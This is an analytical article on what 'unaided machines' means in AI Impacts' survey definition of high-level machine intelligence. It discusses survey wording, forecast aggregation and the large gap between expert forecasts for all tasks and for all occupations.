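# "Unaided machines" in the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence

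## The survey question and where its wording came from

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the hypothetical point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote this definition for a series of surveys. AI researchers' estimates of when HLMI will arrive are among the most quoted forecasts of human-level AI. In the 2023 survey, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047. AI Impacts asks other respondents in the same surveys when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Their estimates are more than sixty years later, though this sounds like much the same event. The questionnaire never defines "unaided", so any account of what the researchers were forecasting has to begin with the exact words they saw.

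The series is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first round in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 people replied, a response rate of 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a journal article covering the second and third rounds, reports 738 replies to the second round in 2022, a response rate of 17%.

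For 2023 the team expanded from two publication venues to six and paid respondents $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the earlier preprint on that round, reports 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random subset of questions, so only 1,714 people forecast HLMI and 774 forecast the automation of occupations. Grace led a fourth round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its results as still to come.

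### The question about tasks

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the full three-sentence definition of HLMI. The first sentence, quoted above, includes several requirements.

The definition uses the phrase "unaided machines" without explaining to respondents what kind of aid is ruled out. It could mean help from human supervisors, human colleagues or something else.

"Every task" means that HLMI has not arrived if people keep an advantage at even one task. A former AI Impacts employee explains in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that Grace meant "task" broadly enough to count a whole occupation as one complicated task. The questionnaire does not include this explanation.

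"Better and more cheaply" means that a machine has to pass two tests. A machine that outperforms a surgeon at ten times the surgeon's cost fails. In its notes on the concept of human-level AI, AI Impacts separates systems that match people at any cost from systems that do so at human cost, and the HLMI definition clearly belongs with the second kind. The definition doesn't specify whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones.

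The second sentence is an exclusion: "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The questionnaire's example is being accepted as a jury member. A court that seats only people would reject a machine however good its judgment, so without this sentence HLMI might never arrive, for reasons unrelated to AI. The instruction excludes only *aspects* of tasks, so weighing the evidence in a trial presumably still counts, and only the requirement to be a person is ignored.

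The definition ends with "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents are to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody uses them for it. An employer who keeps human staff out of habit, or because a contract requires it, does not delay HLMI. The questionnaire is more exact about feasibility for narrow tasks such as folding laundry, where "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. The HLMI definition gives no such criterion, and the question that follows it asks about HLMI "existing", which is slightly at odds with the instruction to think only about feasibility.

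Respondents should also "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts of HLMI leave aside the possibility of wars or collapses that would halt research.

### How three answers become a forecast

Each respondent then gives three numbers in one of two randomly assigned formats. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. In the *fixed-years framing*, they estimate how likely HLMI is in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats produce three points on a curve of probability against time.

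Take two invented respondents. Ana gets the first format and answers 5, 20 and 55 years. Ben gets the second and answers 4%, 9% and 20%. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, choosing the member of the gamma family (a flexible set of curves that climb from zero towards 100%) with the smallest squared errors. They then average the curves, with equal weight for each person:

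$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability of HLMI within $t$ years on respondent $i$'s curve, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The *aggregate forecast* is this averaged curve, and the headline date is the year when it crosses 50%. After 40 years, Ana's curve is at about 80% and Ben's is at 20%. Their average is 50%, so together they "predict" HLMI in 40 years.

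Neither Ana nor Ben said that. Ana's own even-odds date is 20 years away. Ben's fitted curve reaches 50% only after about 100 years, and that date is an extrapolation, because the survey didn't ask him about anything beyond year 40. The method averages probabilities. Averaging the two even-odds dates would give a different answer, about 60 years. The method also assumes that everyone thinks HLMI will happen eventually, because every gamma curve approaches 100%. When people wrote "never" in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

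The two framings produce different curves, although they should produce the same one. In *Some survey results!*, a post on the 2016 results, Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent said 40 years when asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance, but said 30% when asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years. This is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it asks. The forecasting literature offered no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight in the 2016 analysis, and the team has continued to combine them.

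The 2017 paper lists the years in the second format as 10, 25 and 50, but the questionnaire has 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 for occupations. The 40 was a mistake, which the team repeated in later rounds to keep the results comparable.

### The question about occupations

Respondents who do not get the HLMI question first may instead get a block of questions about jobs. This block opens by explaining that an occupation counts as "fully automatable" once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply" than people can. The next two sentences repeat the HLMI question's exclusion of human advantages, including the jury member example, and its instruction about feasibility, changing only *tasks* to *occupations*.

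Respondents then forecast when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also name an occupation they expect to be among the last and forecast when it will become fully automatable, with a reminder to consider feasibility. After these forecasts, they reach the question about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". A closing sentence restates this as the point when "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people.

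That closing sentence omits "unaided", but the requirement still applies because FAOL depends on the phrase "fully automatable", which respondents have read a few lines earlier means automatable by unaided machines. The FAOL question differs instead from the question about high-level machine intelligence in that it asks about occupations rather than tasks, comes at the end of a series of examples, and lacks the condition about undisrupted science. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire for the second round, keeps both definitions word for word, and the published account of the 2023 round quotes them unchanged.

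### The shortened definitions of 2017

Most people encountered these questions in the 2017 paper, which had room for only part of the wording. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues printed only the first of the three sentences. For FAOL, they printed only the end of the block, from "when all occupations are fully automatable" onwards, omitting the explanation of what "fully automatable" means.

| Part of the wording | HLMI in the questionnaire | HLMI in the 2017 paper | FAOL in the questionnaire | FAOL in the 2017 paper |
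|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unaided" machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore the advantages of being human | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Someone who had only the paper would see "unaided machines" in one definition and "machines" in the other, and could reasonably conclude that "unaided" is the difference between them. The paper calls the two questions "logically similar", which does not settle whether it is. The 2018 journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* prints the same short definition of HLMI. The abstract of the paper on the 2023 survey is also slightly inconsistent. It refers to "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" but omits "unaided" when it mentions occupations becoming fully automatable. The body of that paper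 quotes "unaided" in both definitions.

The misreading would not explain the forecasts. If only HLMI required machines to work without help, it would be the harder milestone and should come later, but respondents put it decades earlier.

In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, posted on the Bayesian Investor Blog on 1 June 2017, Peter (2017) calculated that the dates in the abstract implied 75 years in which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people but could not automate every occupation. Peter responded "Huh?" and then suggested that some occupations may consist mostly of having status. The abstract does not contain the word "unaided", so the puzzle does not depend on it.

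### From Müller and Bostrom to 2016

AI Impacts took the term HLMI from a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines HLMI as a machine intelligence that can do the work of "most human professions" and do it "at least as well as a typical human".

Müller and Bostrom chose a new name and described what the machine can do, because "human-level intelligence" was an elusive notion that met with resistance, and existing labels such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. One expert still replied that they could not tell what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what they meant by "most", which could refer to most of the professions that exist or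 to the professions in which most people work. A machine might manage the second long before the first, since a few common jobs employ a great many people.

Grace and colleagues consulted all the earlier surveys of AI experts and based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's. They wanted to capture what people usually mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI", and they describe their version as "more demanding". They changed "most human professions" to "every task" and "at least as well as a typical human" to better than human workers, and they added a requirement of lower cost. Grace says they did this partly because they feared that people had taken the old definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. They copied the condition about undisrupted scientific activity unchanged. It probably appears in the HLMI question and not in the FAOL question only because the HLMI question has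 a predecessor in the older survey.

"Unaided" is not in Müller and Bostrom's definition. It first appears in 2016, along with the sentences about human advantages and feasibility, and AI Impacts does not appear to have published a reason for it. The notes on method in the 2017 paper explain why the definition was changed to cover all tasks and include cost, and Grace's post explains the wish for a higher bar. The FAQ describes how the team tested questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant, but it does not report how anyone interpreted "unaided". One guess, which fits the wish for a higher bar, is that the word was meant to exclude machines that need a person's help to match a person.

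## What "unaided" excludes and how respondents may have read it

People can help a machine before, during and after a task. They build it, produce the data it learns from, choose and explain the task, step in when the machine gets stuck, and check its output. "Unaided" could rule out all of this help or only part of it, and at least three readings are possible.

The most lenient reading is that the machine *works alone*, with nobody helping during the task. A person may still assign the task and look at the result afterwards. A translation system passes if it can translate a whole novel by itself, and it fails if a human translator has to translate the puns.

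On a stricter reading, "unaided" also means *unsupervised*, so nobody sets the machine's tasks, watches it or checks its output. A translation system, for example, would have to find books worth translating and decide when a translation is good enough to print. If HLMI requires this, a machine that translates better than any human but waits for instructions does not qualify.

Under the strictest reading, the machine would have to be self-sustaining, with nobody maintaining it or supplying its training data. Today's language models would not qualify, however well they translated, because they learned from text that people wrote.

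All three readings of "unaided" exclude tools. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) points out that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and that in this sense a microscope might be "super-human". But a microscope needs a person to look through it, so it is not unaided. The same page lists several ambiguities in the phrase "human-level AI", such as running costs, which human abilities matter and whether the system must actually have been built. The list does not include human help, although the page quotes the HLMI definition in full.

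### The reading that fits the text best

AI Impacts has not explained what "unaided" means, so this is an interpretation. The definition applies the word to machines as they "accomplish" a task, which suggests that it means working alone, without help during the task.

Other parts of the 2016 questionnaire point the same way. One narrow task is to "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, "including generating the theorems to prove". The second phrase would be unnecessary if working without people already included choosing the problem. Other tasks explicitly allow human-made training data. A system that has to recognize an object after seeing one picture of it may train on labeled images of other objects, and a system that translates speech in a new language may use existing data for other languages. AI Impacts evidently pictured machines that people had built and trained,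 but respondents may have had something else in mind.

Human workers also get help from teachers, from managers who assign their work and often from colleagues who check it. It would be odd to demand more independence from a machine than from the worker it is supposed to outperform. A sensible version of the working-alone reading would therefore allow a machine only the instructions and review that a competent worker would get. For example, a reviewer could read and approve the machine's code, but a reviewer who had to rewrite half of it would be doing the programmer's job.

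The stricter readings also matter less than they seem to because the definition covers "every task". People are paid to assign work, check results, repair servers and label data. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do these too, so once HLMI exists on the working-alone reading, machines could supervise and maintain one another. People might still do this work, but the question is about feasibility. One possible exception is deciding what is worth doing at all. Being human may be an intrinsic advantage there, in which case the definition excludes it. Another is that machines may still depend on data that people produced in the past.

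So the end point is nearly the same under each reading, but how close a particular system is to it depends on the reading. Anyone who forecasts HLMI by extrapolating from current systems has to judge how close those systems are.

### Workers who use AI

The definition applies "unaided" to machines but not to human workers. Nobody would take away an accountant's spreadsheet before comparing the accountant with a machine. By the same logic, a worker in 2045 keeps whatever AI the office has by then, so the machine would have to beat a person who is using a machine just like it.

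This is a much harder test. Write $q_M$ and $c_M$ for the quality and cost of the machine's work, and $q_W$ and $c_W$ for the worker's. The machine passes if

$$q_M > q_W \quad \text{and} \quad c_M < c_W.$$

If the worker uses the same machine and also earns a wage, $c_W$ is $c_M$ plus the wage, so the machine alone is always cheaper and the comparison depends on quality. A worker who can tell when to overrule the machine will do at least as well as the machine alone. HLMI would then arrive only when people could add nothing to any task, or made the results worse by interfering.

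The text gives some support to both readings. Two of the narrow tasks in the questionnaire compare the machine with an expert "with internet access", while the HLMI definition doesn't mention the workers' tools, which suggests that they have none. The authors also wanted to capture human-level AI, and the natural measure of that is what people can do by themselves. On the other hand, Grace and colleagues introduce HLMI in the 2017 paper by pointing to the social consequences of machines doing all tasks more cost-effectively. An employer deciding whether to use such machines would compare them with workers using their usual tools, including software. The wording slightly favours a comparison with workers who use AI, but this is a close call, and respondents in 2016 had less reason to think about it than respondents would now.

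### One machine or many

"Machines" is plural, so taken literally, HLMI could consist of many thousands of specialized systems, such as a robot that only performs surgery and a program that only drafts contracts, even if none of them could do another's job. The last sentence of the FAOL question has the same form: for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do it. However, Müller and Bostrom's definition refers to a single machine intelligence, and Grace and colleagues wanted theirs to capture "general AI" as opposed to narrow AI. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) were less ambiguous, asking when machines could "collectively" perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

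The plural "machines" favors counting specialized machines together, but HLMI might be harder to reach with them than with one general system. The cost of developing a bookkeeping machine is spread over millions of customers. Restoring a rare type of clock may employ a dozen people in the world, and a machine built only for that work would probably never be cheaper than those people. A general system could restore the clocks at little extra expense. Specialized machines also need someone or something to assign tasks and pass work between them. If a person does this, it is doubtful that the machines are unaided.

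### An example with invented figures

Suppose an insurer has to decide whether to pay claims. It can use people, an old machine, a new machine, or a person who checks a machine's decisions.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90% | $20 |
| Old machine alone | 88% | $2 |
| Person checking the old machine | 96% | $9 |
| New machine alone | 94% | $2 |
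| Person checking the new machine | 98% | $8 |

The old machine is cheap, but it makes more mistakes than a person, so it fails by itself. A respondent who regards checking as ordinary supervision, not as aid, would credit the machine with 96% accuracy at $9 a claim, which is more accurate and cheaper than the person alone. The same machine can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the respondent counts the checker as a helper.

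Without help, the new machine beats a person working alone on accuracy and cost, so it passes for this task on the working-alone reading. It fails if the worker may use AI, because a person checking the machine is right 98% of the time and the machine alone makes three times as many mistakes, although it is $6 cheaper per claim. On the unsupervised reading, the machine passes only if nobody has to send it claims or look at its decisions.

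Whether the machine is cheaper than a person also depends on how many claims share the cost of maintenance. Suppose engineers and data labelers cost $1 million a year. If the insurer handles a million claims a year, maintenance adds $1 to each, and the new machine costs $3 a claim. If it handles 50,000, maintenance adds $20, the machine costs $22 a claim, and a person is cheaper. On the self-sustaining reading, the volume doesn't matter, because a machine that needs engineers is not unaided.

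Two respondents who imagine a machine like these could agree about the technology yet give dates years apart for when it "accomplishes" the task, and the survey records only the dates.

### Three invented projects

Research and programming raise the same questions, and the work has more stages than an insurance claim. The three projects below are invented too.

In the first case, a mathematician steers an AI model towards a proof, and the model finishes the last part by itself. The steering is help during the task, so the proof as a whole is not the work of an unaided machine, even on the most lenient reading. The last part might be unaided work if someone counted it as a separate task. Checking the finished proof is not aid on the working-alone reading, because mathematicians also check one another's proofs.

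The result also depends on whether the machine is compared with a human who can use AI. If neither the mathematician nor the model could have found the proof alone, the unaided model does as well as a mathematician without AI but worse than one with it. Nobody may know whether the model needed help, because a successful collaboration doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

The second project comes much closer to unaided work. A researcher gives a model a problem, and the model finds a new algorithm for it with no further human input. On the working-alone reading, the model found the algorithm unaided. A publishable result also needs a proof that the algorithm is correct and a write-up that others can follow. If people supply those, whether the model accomplished the task unaided depends on whether the task includes them. On the unsupervised reading, the project is not unaided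 because a person chose the problem. On the self-sustaining reading, no work by a model trained on human writing counts as unaided, including this project.

In the third example, a model rewrites a large program in a different programming language while one engineer supervises. This clearly fails the unsupervised reading. On the working-alone reading, the work could still count as unaided if the engineer only set the goal and reviewed the results, as a manager does for human programmers, but not if the engineer kept redirecting the model or repairing its mistakes. "Supervising" covers both roles, so a survey respondent who thinks of such a project has to decide how much involvement counts as aid, which the definition leaves open.

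### What is known of respondents' readings

AI Impacts asked some respondents how they had interpreted the question. In 2016 the survey software gave each respondent a random number, and those with numbers from 21 to 30 saw an optional box under the HLMI question with the prompt "Do you have any comments on your interpretation of this question?" Those with numbers from 31 to 40 saw a box about which considerations had been important to them. If the numbers ran evenly from 1 to 100, each box reached about one respondent in ten. At most about 35 of the 352 respondents could then have commented on their interpretation, and the actual number must be lower because some respondents never got the HLMI question. AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire has the same two boxes.

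No answers from these boxes appear to be public, so there is currently no published evidence of how any respondent read "unaided". For 2016, AI Impacts published an analysis of a different free-text question, about what people misunderstand when they worry about AI. One person sorted 74 respondents' answers into categories and another checked the sorting. AI Impacts published no comparable analysis of the comments on interpretation. Its 2022 results page doesn't report any of these comments either, though it links to an anonymized dataset, and Grace and colleagues provide one with the 2025 journal article. The comments may not be in those files, since researchers often remove free text that could identify someone.

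Published accounts of the interviews the team held while writing the surveys don't show how people read "unaided". Grace and colleagues developed the 2016 questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers, but their paper does not describe what the researchers said about the HLMI definition. For 2023 the team interviewed AI researchers and students to test new questions, and the HLMI question was not new. The testing still seems to have produced some evidence about it, because in the 2024 preprint Grace and colleagues cite "our experience with question testing" when they suggest that people may interpret the HLMI and FAOL questions differently, for instance over physical work or adoption. Human help is not among their examples, and the corresponding passage in the journal article omits the remark about testing.

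The forecasts offer a little indirect evidence of how respondents read "unaided". HLMI includes proving theorems, so a consistent forecaster could not expect HLMI before machines that prove publishable theorems "autonomously". Yet in the fixed-probabilities framing in 2016, the median respondent gave HLMI an even chance in 40 years and the theorems an even chance in 50. Perhaps people took "autonomously" to be more demanding than "unaided". But the fixed-years framing has the opposite order, with a 20% chance of the theorems within 20 years and a 10% chance of HLMI. The 2023 survey's aggregate forecast similarly puts HLMI 24 years away but the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. These comparisons mostly involve different people's answers, and in 2016 some narrow tasks had as few as 24 respondents. They suggest that many people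 did not work through what "every task" includes, which makes it less likely that they settled on an exact meaning for "unaided".

Respondents had little time to work out what "unaided" excludes. In 2016, AI Impacts told them that the whole seven-part survey would take about 12 minutes. In the later rounds, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. Some people misread much plainer instructions. In 2023, the team discarded answers from 206 people who had given a milestone a lower probability of happening within a longer period than within a shorter one, which is impossible.

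A survey could test whether the word "unaided" affects answers about HLMI by telling a random half of respondents that a person may assign and check the machine's work, and telling the other half that nobody may. None of the first three rounds included this comparison. In 2023 Grace and colleagues ran a similar test on the definition of AI safety research. They added an example to the definition for a random half of the people who got that question, and found no significant difference in the answers of the 1,329 respondents.

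## Forecasts for all tasks compared with forecasts for all occupations

In its first three rounds, AI Impacts randomly assigned people either the HLMI question or the block about jobs that ends with FAOL. The two groups should therefore have had much the same opinions about AI, so a large difference between their forecasts must come mostly from the questions. AI Impacts did not randomize the word "unaided" in those rounds. The figures below are from the same three rounds. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, has since reported the results of the 2024 round.

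### The size of the gap

The table shows the year in which each aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714 respondents) | 2116 (774 respondents) | 69 years |

The 2016 dates come from adding the 45 and 122 years that Grace and colleagues reported in the 2017 paper to the year of the survey. The journal article on the later rounds gives the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136, not 2138.

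The forecasts are much closer at 10%. In 2016, HLMI reached a 10% chance after 9 years and FAOL after 20. In 2023 the dates were 2027 and 2037. (For HLMI, the 2022 survey had 2029.)

The gap is so much wider at 50% partly because the FAOL curve is very flat. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the probability of FAOL reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. The same three dates for HLMI were 2031, 2047 and 2110. On a curve as flat as FAOL's, a small change of opinion moves the 50% date by decades. This may be why the 50% date for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the date for HLMI moved by 1 year and then 13.

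The FAOL date also averages two groups of respondents with very different forecasts. Adamczewski found that the individual curves for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so few people hold the view that the average describes. Hardly anyone rules FAOL out forever, though. The mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, and the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, so fewer than 1% of those answers can have been "never".

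The answers that people typed in, before any curve-fitting, show the gap more directly. These are the medians from AI Impacts for 2016 and from Adamczewski for 2023:

| Median answer | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
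| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |

(The 2017 paper has 100 years where the table has 90.) The median chance within 20 years was 10 percentage points higher for HLMI than for FAOL in 2016, and 28 points higher in 2023. Over the same period, the ratio between the two medians fell from a thousand to fifteen. The 2016 ratio was so large mainly because the median for FAOL was 0.01%, which means practically no chance.

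The answer format cannot explain this gap, because both groups were split evenly between the two formats and the gap appears in each. Format does affect the forecasts, and in 2023 the HLMI forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and after 34 in the fixed-years framing. For 2016, Grace and colleagues estimated that the fixed-probabilities framing shortened a person's forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI by about 29%, after allowing for region, seniority, citations and gender. Moving from HLMI to FAOL has a larger effect, and in 2023 it nearly quadrupled the wait, from 24 years to 93.

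Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations also matters more than where respondents studied, which was the most striking difference between groups in 2016. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those from North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169. So even the North American group expected HLMI 30 years earlier than the Asian group expected FAOL.

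### Why the order is a problem

Let $t_k$ be the year in which unaided machines can first do task $k$ better and more cheaply than people. HLMI arrives when they can do the last of the tasks. If every occupation is either a task or a set of tasks, machines can do every occupation by then at the latest:

$$T_{\text{FAOL}} \le T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max_k t_k$$

FAOL could come earlier than HLMI, because some tasks may belong to no occupation, but it could not come later. A consistent forecaster must therefore consider FAOL at least as likely as HLMI to arrive by any given year. Averaging many such forecasts would preserve this order, but the survey found the reverse. AI Impacts noted on its 2016 results page that HLMI logically has to come after FAOL.

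The inconsistency appears even with a single occupation. In 2016 the median respondent gave machines an even chance of replacing AI researchers within 50 years, ten years later than the median for HLMI. The median chance within 20 years was 1% for AI researchers and 10% for HLMI. "Every task" surely includes AI research, so respondents forecast a later date for one part of HLMI than for HLMI itself.

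Different people forecast HLMI and the automation of AI research, so this doesn't show that any particular person was inconsistent. But the questions were assigned at random, which suggests that many respondents would have answered the other question with a date incompatible with the one they gave. Someone who saw both questions together might have noticed the conflict and changed an answer.

The answers within the jobs block may show a real inconsistency. Among respondents who had studied in Asia, the aggregate forecast in 2016 reached 50% after 109 years for AI researchers but after 104 years for all occupations, which include AI researchers. This is weak evidence because the difference is small and both dates depend on extrapolated curves.

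### Possible explanations

In the preprint on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but list several possible explanations. Judging by the wording of the questions and the other answers, some of these are much more likely than others.

Just before the FAOL question, respondents name a job they expect to be among the last automated and forecast when that will happen, so they are already thinking about a hard case. In 2016, the median forecast for an even chance of automating that job was 100 years, about the same as for FAOL. Respondents seem to have answered the FAOL question largely by repeating their forecast for the hardest job they could think of, which is a sensible approach.

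The date of HLMI also depends on the hardest task, but AI Impacts did not ask the HLMI group to look for it. A person who pictures a few typical tasks, such as translating a letter or reading a scan, will give an earlier date than a person who searches for the task that machines will master last. This would explain both the direction and the size of the gap. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking a random part of the HLMI group to name a task that will be among the last that machines master.

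**Undisrupted science.** Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. People who expect a war or a collapse could therefore give FAOL a later date without contradicting themselves. But they would have to be nearly certain of it. Let $N$ mean that no such disruption happens in the next 20 years. Then, for that period,

$$P(\text{FAOL}) \ge P(\text{HLMI}) \ge P(N) \times P(\text{HLMI} \mid N)$$

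With the 2023 medians, this gives $2\% \ge P(N) \times 30\%$, so $P(N)$ is at most about 7%. A person who held both median views would have to believe that a major disruption within 20 years had a chance of at least 93%. With the 2016 medians, the chance would be at least 99.9%. Yet in the 2016 jobs block, which also lacked the assumption, the median chance that machines could replace truck drivers was 75% within 20 years and 95% within 50. People who were almost sure that research was about to collapse are very unlikely to have given those answers.

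The HLMI question is about the chance of HLMI "existing", while the FAOL definition ends with machines that "could be built". Something can be buildable for years before anyone builds it, so this difference should make HLMI forecasts later, which makes the gap harder to explain.

Physical work may account for some individual answers, but probably not for most of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Grace and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The need for robotics could then delay only their forecasts for FAOL. But in 2016 the median for surgeons was 30 years, 20 years earlier than for AI researchers, whose work is almost entirely mental. In 2023, when people named jobs likely to be among the last automated, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with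 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. Some of these jobs need skilled hands, but construction and repair are not among the five largest categories.

"Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, so respondents may have forecast adoption instead of what machines could do. The definition and the question about the last job both include a reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption, yet the last-job question still got a median of 100 years in 2016. If respondents had switched from feasibility to adoption when they reached FAOL, its date should have been clearly later than the one for the last job, and it was not. They may have been thinking of adoption throughout the block of questions, but then their median of 10 years for truck drivers would have meant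 an even chance that the whole trade would switch to machines by 2026.

The logical argument fails if an occupation is more than its tasks. A teacher's tasks include marking an essay and explaining fractions. The job also includes noticing over several months that a pupil has lost confidence and deciding what to do about it, which not everyone would call a task. Respondents who took "task" to mean something short and well specified would have found HLMI much less demanding than FAOL. This fits the result for AI researchers, because choosing a problem worth several years of work is less obviously a task than running an experiment.

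This explanation and the one about examples have the most support, and they could both be right. If the examples caused the gap, it is a framing effect in the strict sense, because both groups forecast the same event but only the FAOL group thought about hard cases. If the groups understood "task" and "occupation" as different things, they forecast different events, and their beliefs may not have conflicted.

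"Unaided" does not belong on this list, because it describes the machines in both definitions. It could contribute to the difference between the forecasts only if respondents read it differently in each, and no published evidence shows that they did. They might have, because one person usually gives a task to another, so a machine that waits for instructions might seem unaided. Holding down an occupation suggests working for years with little direction, which is closer to the unsupervised reading. Even then, the change from "tasks" to "occupations" would be causing the difference.

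The journal version of the paper discusses the gap more briefly and draws on no new data about it. Grace and colleagues still write that they do not know the cause, and they again mention the assumption about science and the sequence of jobs. They no longer suggest physical work or adoption as possible causes. The journal article says that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected, whereas the preprint called the relationship between them "debatable".

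The article also compares the two dates with a projection based on past progress. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this projection covers one research area at a time, while "every task" and "all occupations" both depend on the slowest area. Even if the projection is right, it does not favour the HLMI date by much.

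### Scott Alexander's reading

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the 2016 results on Slate Star Codex and treated the two questions as basically the same. If rewording a question can move the date of human-level AI from 2062 to 2139, Alexander argued, it is "hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion". (Alexander counted from 2017, and gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2037 where the paper has 10%.)

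In the review, Alexander also asks why AI researchers expect their own job to be automated so late, at 80 years in the aggregate forecast. Alexander suggests that they know every awkward detail of their own work but picture writing a bestseller only vaguely, as a matter of being good with words. Alexander also wonders which job could take 40 years longer to automate than AI research, and suspects that the FAOL date comes from framing effects and from people not understanding the question.

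The idea about detail fits the explanation from examples well, since on both accounts work looks harder to automate the more concretely people think about it. The conclusion that experts have no strong opinion is right about the date, which depends heavily on the question. But researchers seem to have fairly stable reactions to each question, even though the two reactions are inconsistent with each other. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and the gap appeared in all three rounds.

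### Combining the two questions

Grace and colleagues have always reported the two forecasts separately, but readers tend to remember only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2024 preprint and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. In a post on the second round, Grace (2022) had already described the headline HLMI figure as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL.

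Adamczewski's remedy is to combine the two forecasts. The method pools the individual curves for both questions and resamples the FAOL answers, which are fewer, until each question has equal weight. It also replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three points, though this hardly changes the result. It then takes the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

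The last of these dates is earlier than the 80% date for either question under the original method (2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL). Combining the questions cannot cause this by itself, because the average of two curves always lies between them. The earlier date results from using the median, which is unaffected by how far the most skeptical respondents are from everyone else. Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that combining the questions is an improvement but "very low" confidence that using the median is, even though the dates depend heavily on that choice.

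There is a good case for combining the questions. They appear to be about the same event, and a single forecast stops people from picking whichever date suits them. Adamczewski also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though those disagree too.

That comparison is weak because those two formats ask about an identically worded event, while HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and only one definition assumes undisrupted science. If respondents took HLMI and FAOL to be different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Weighting the two forecasts equally is also a convention, and different weights would give a different date. If the questions do describe the same event, at least one group's answers are very inaccurate, and combining the forecasts does not show which.

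Adamczewski advises against quoting any single year and prefers to say that experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Even this hides a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of the combined curves are below 1% for 2048 and another quarter are above 60%. Quoting the two original dates together, 2047 and 2116, gives a better picture of what the researchers think, because the gap between them shows most clearly how much the answer depends on the question.

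## How other surveys word the same milestone

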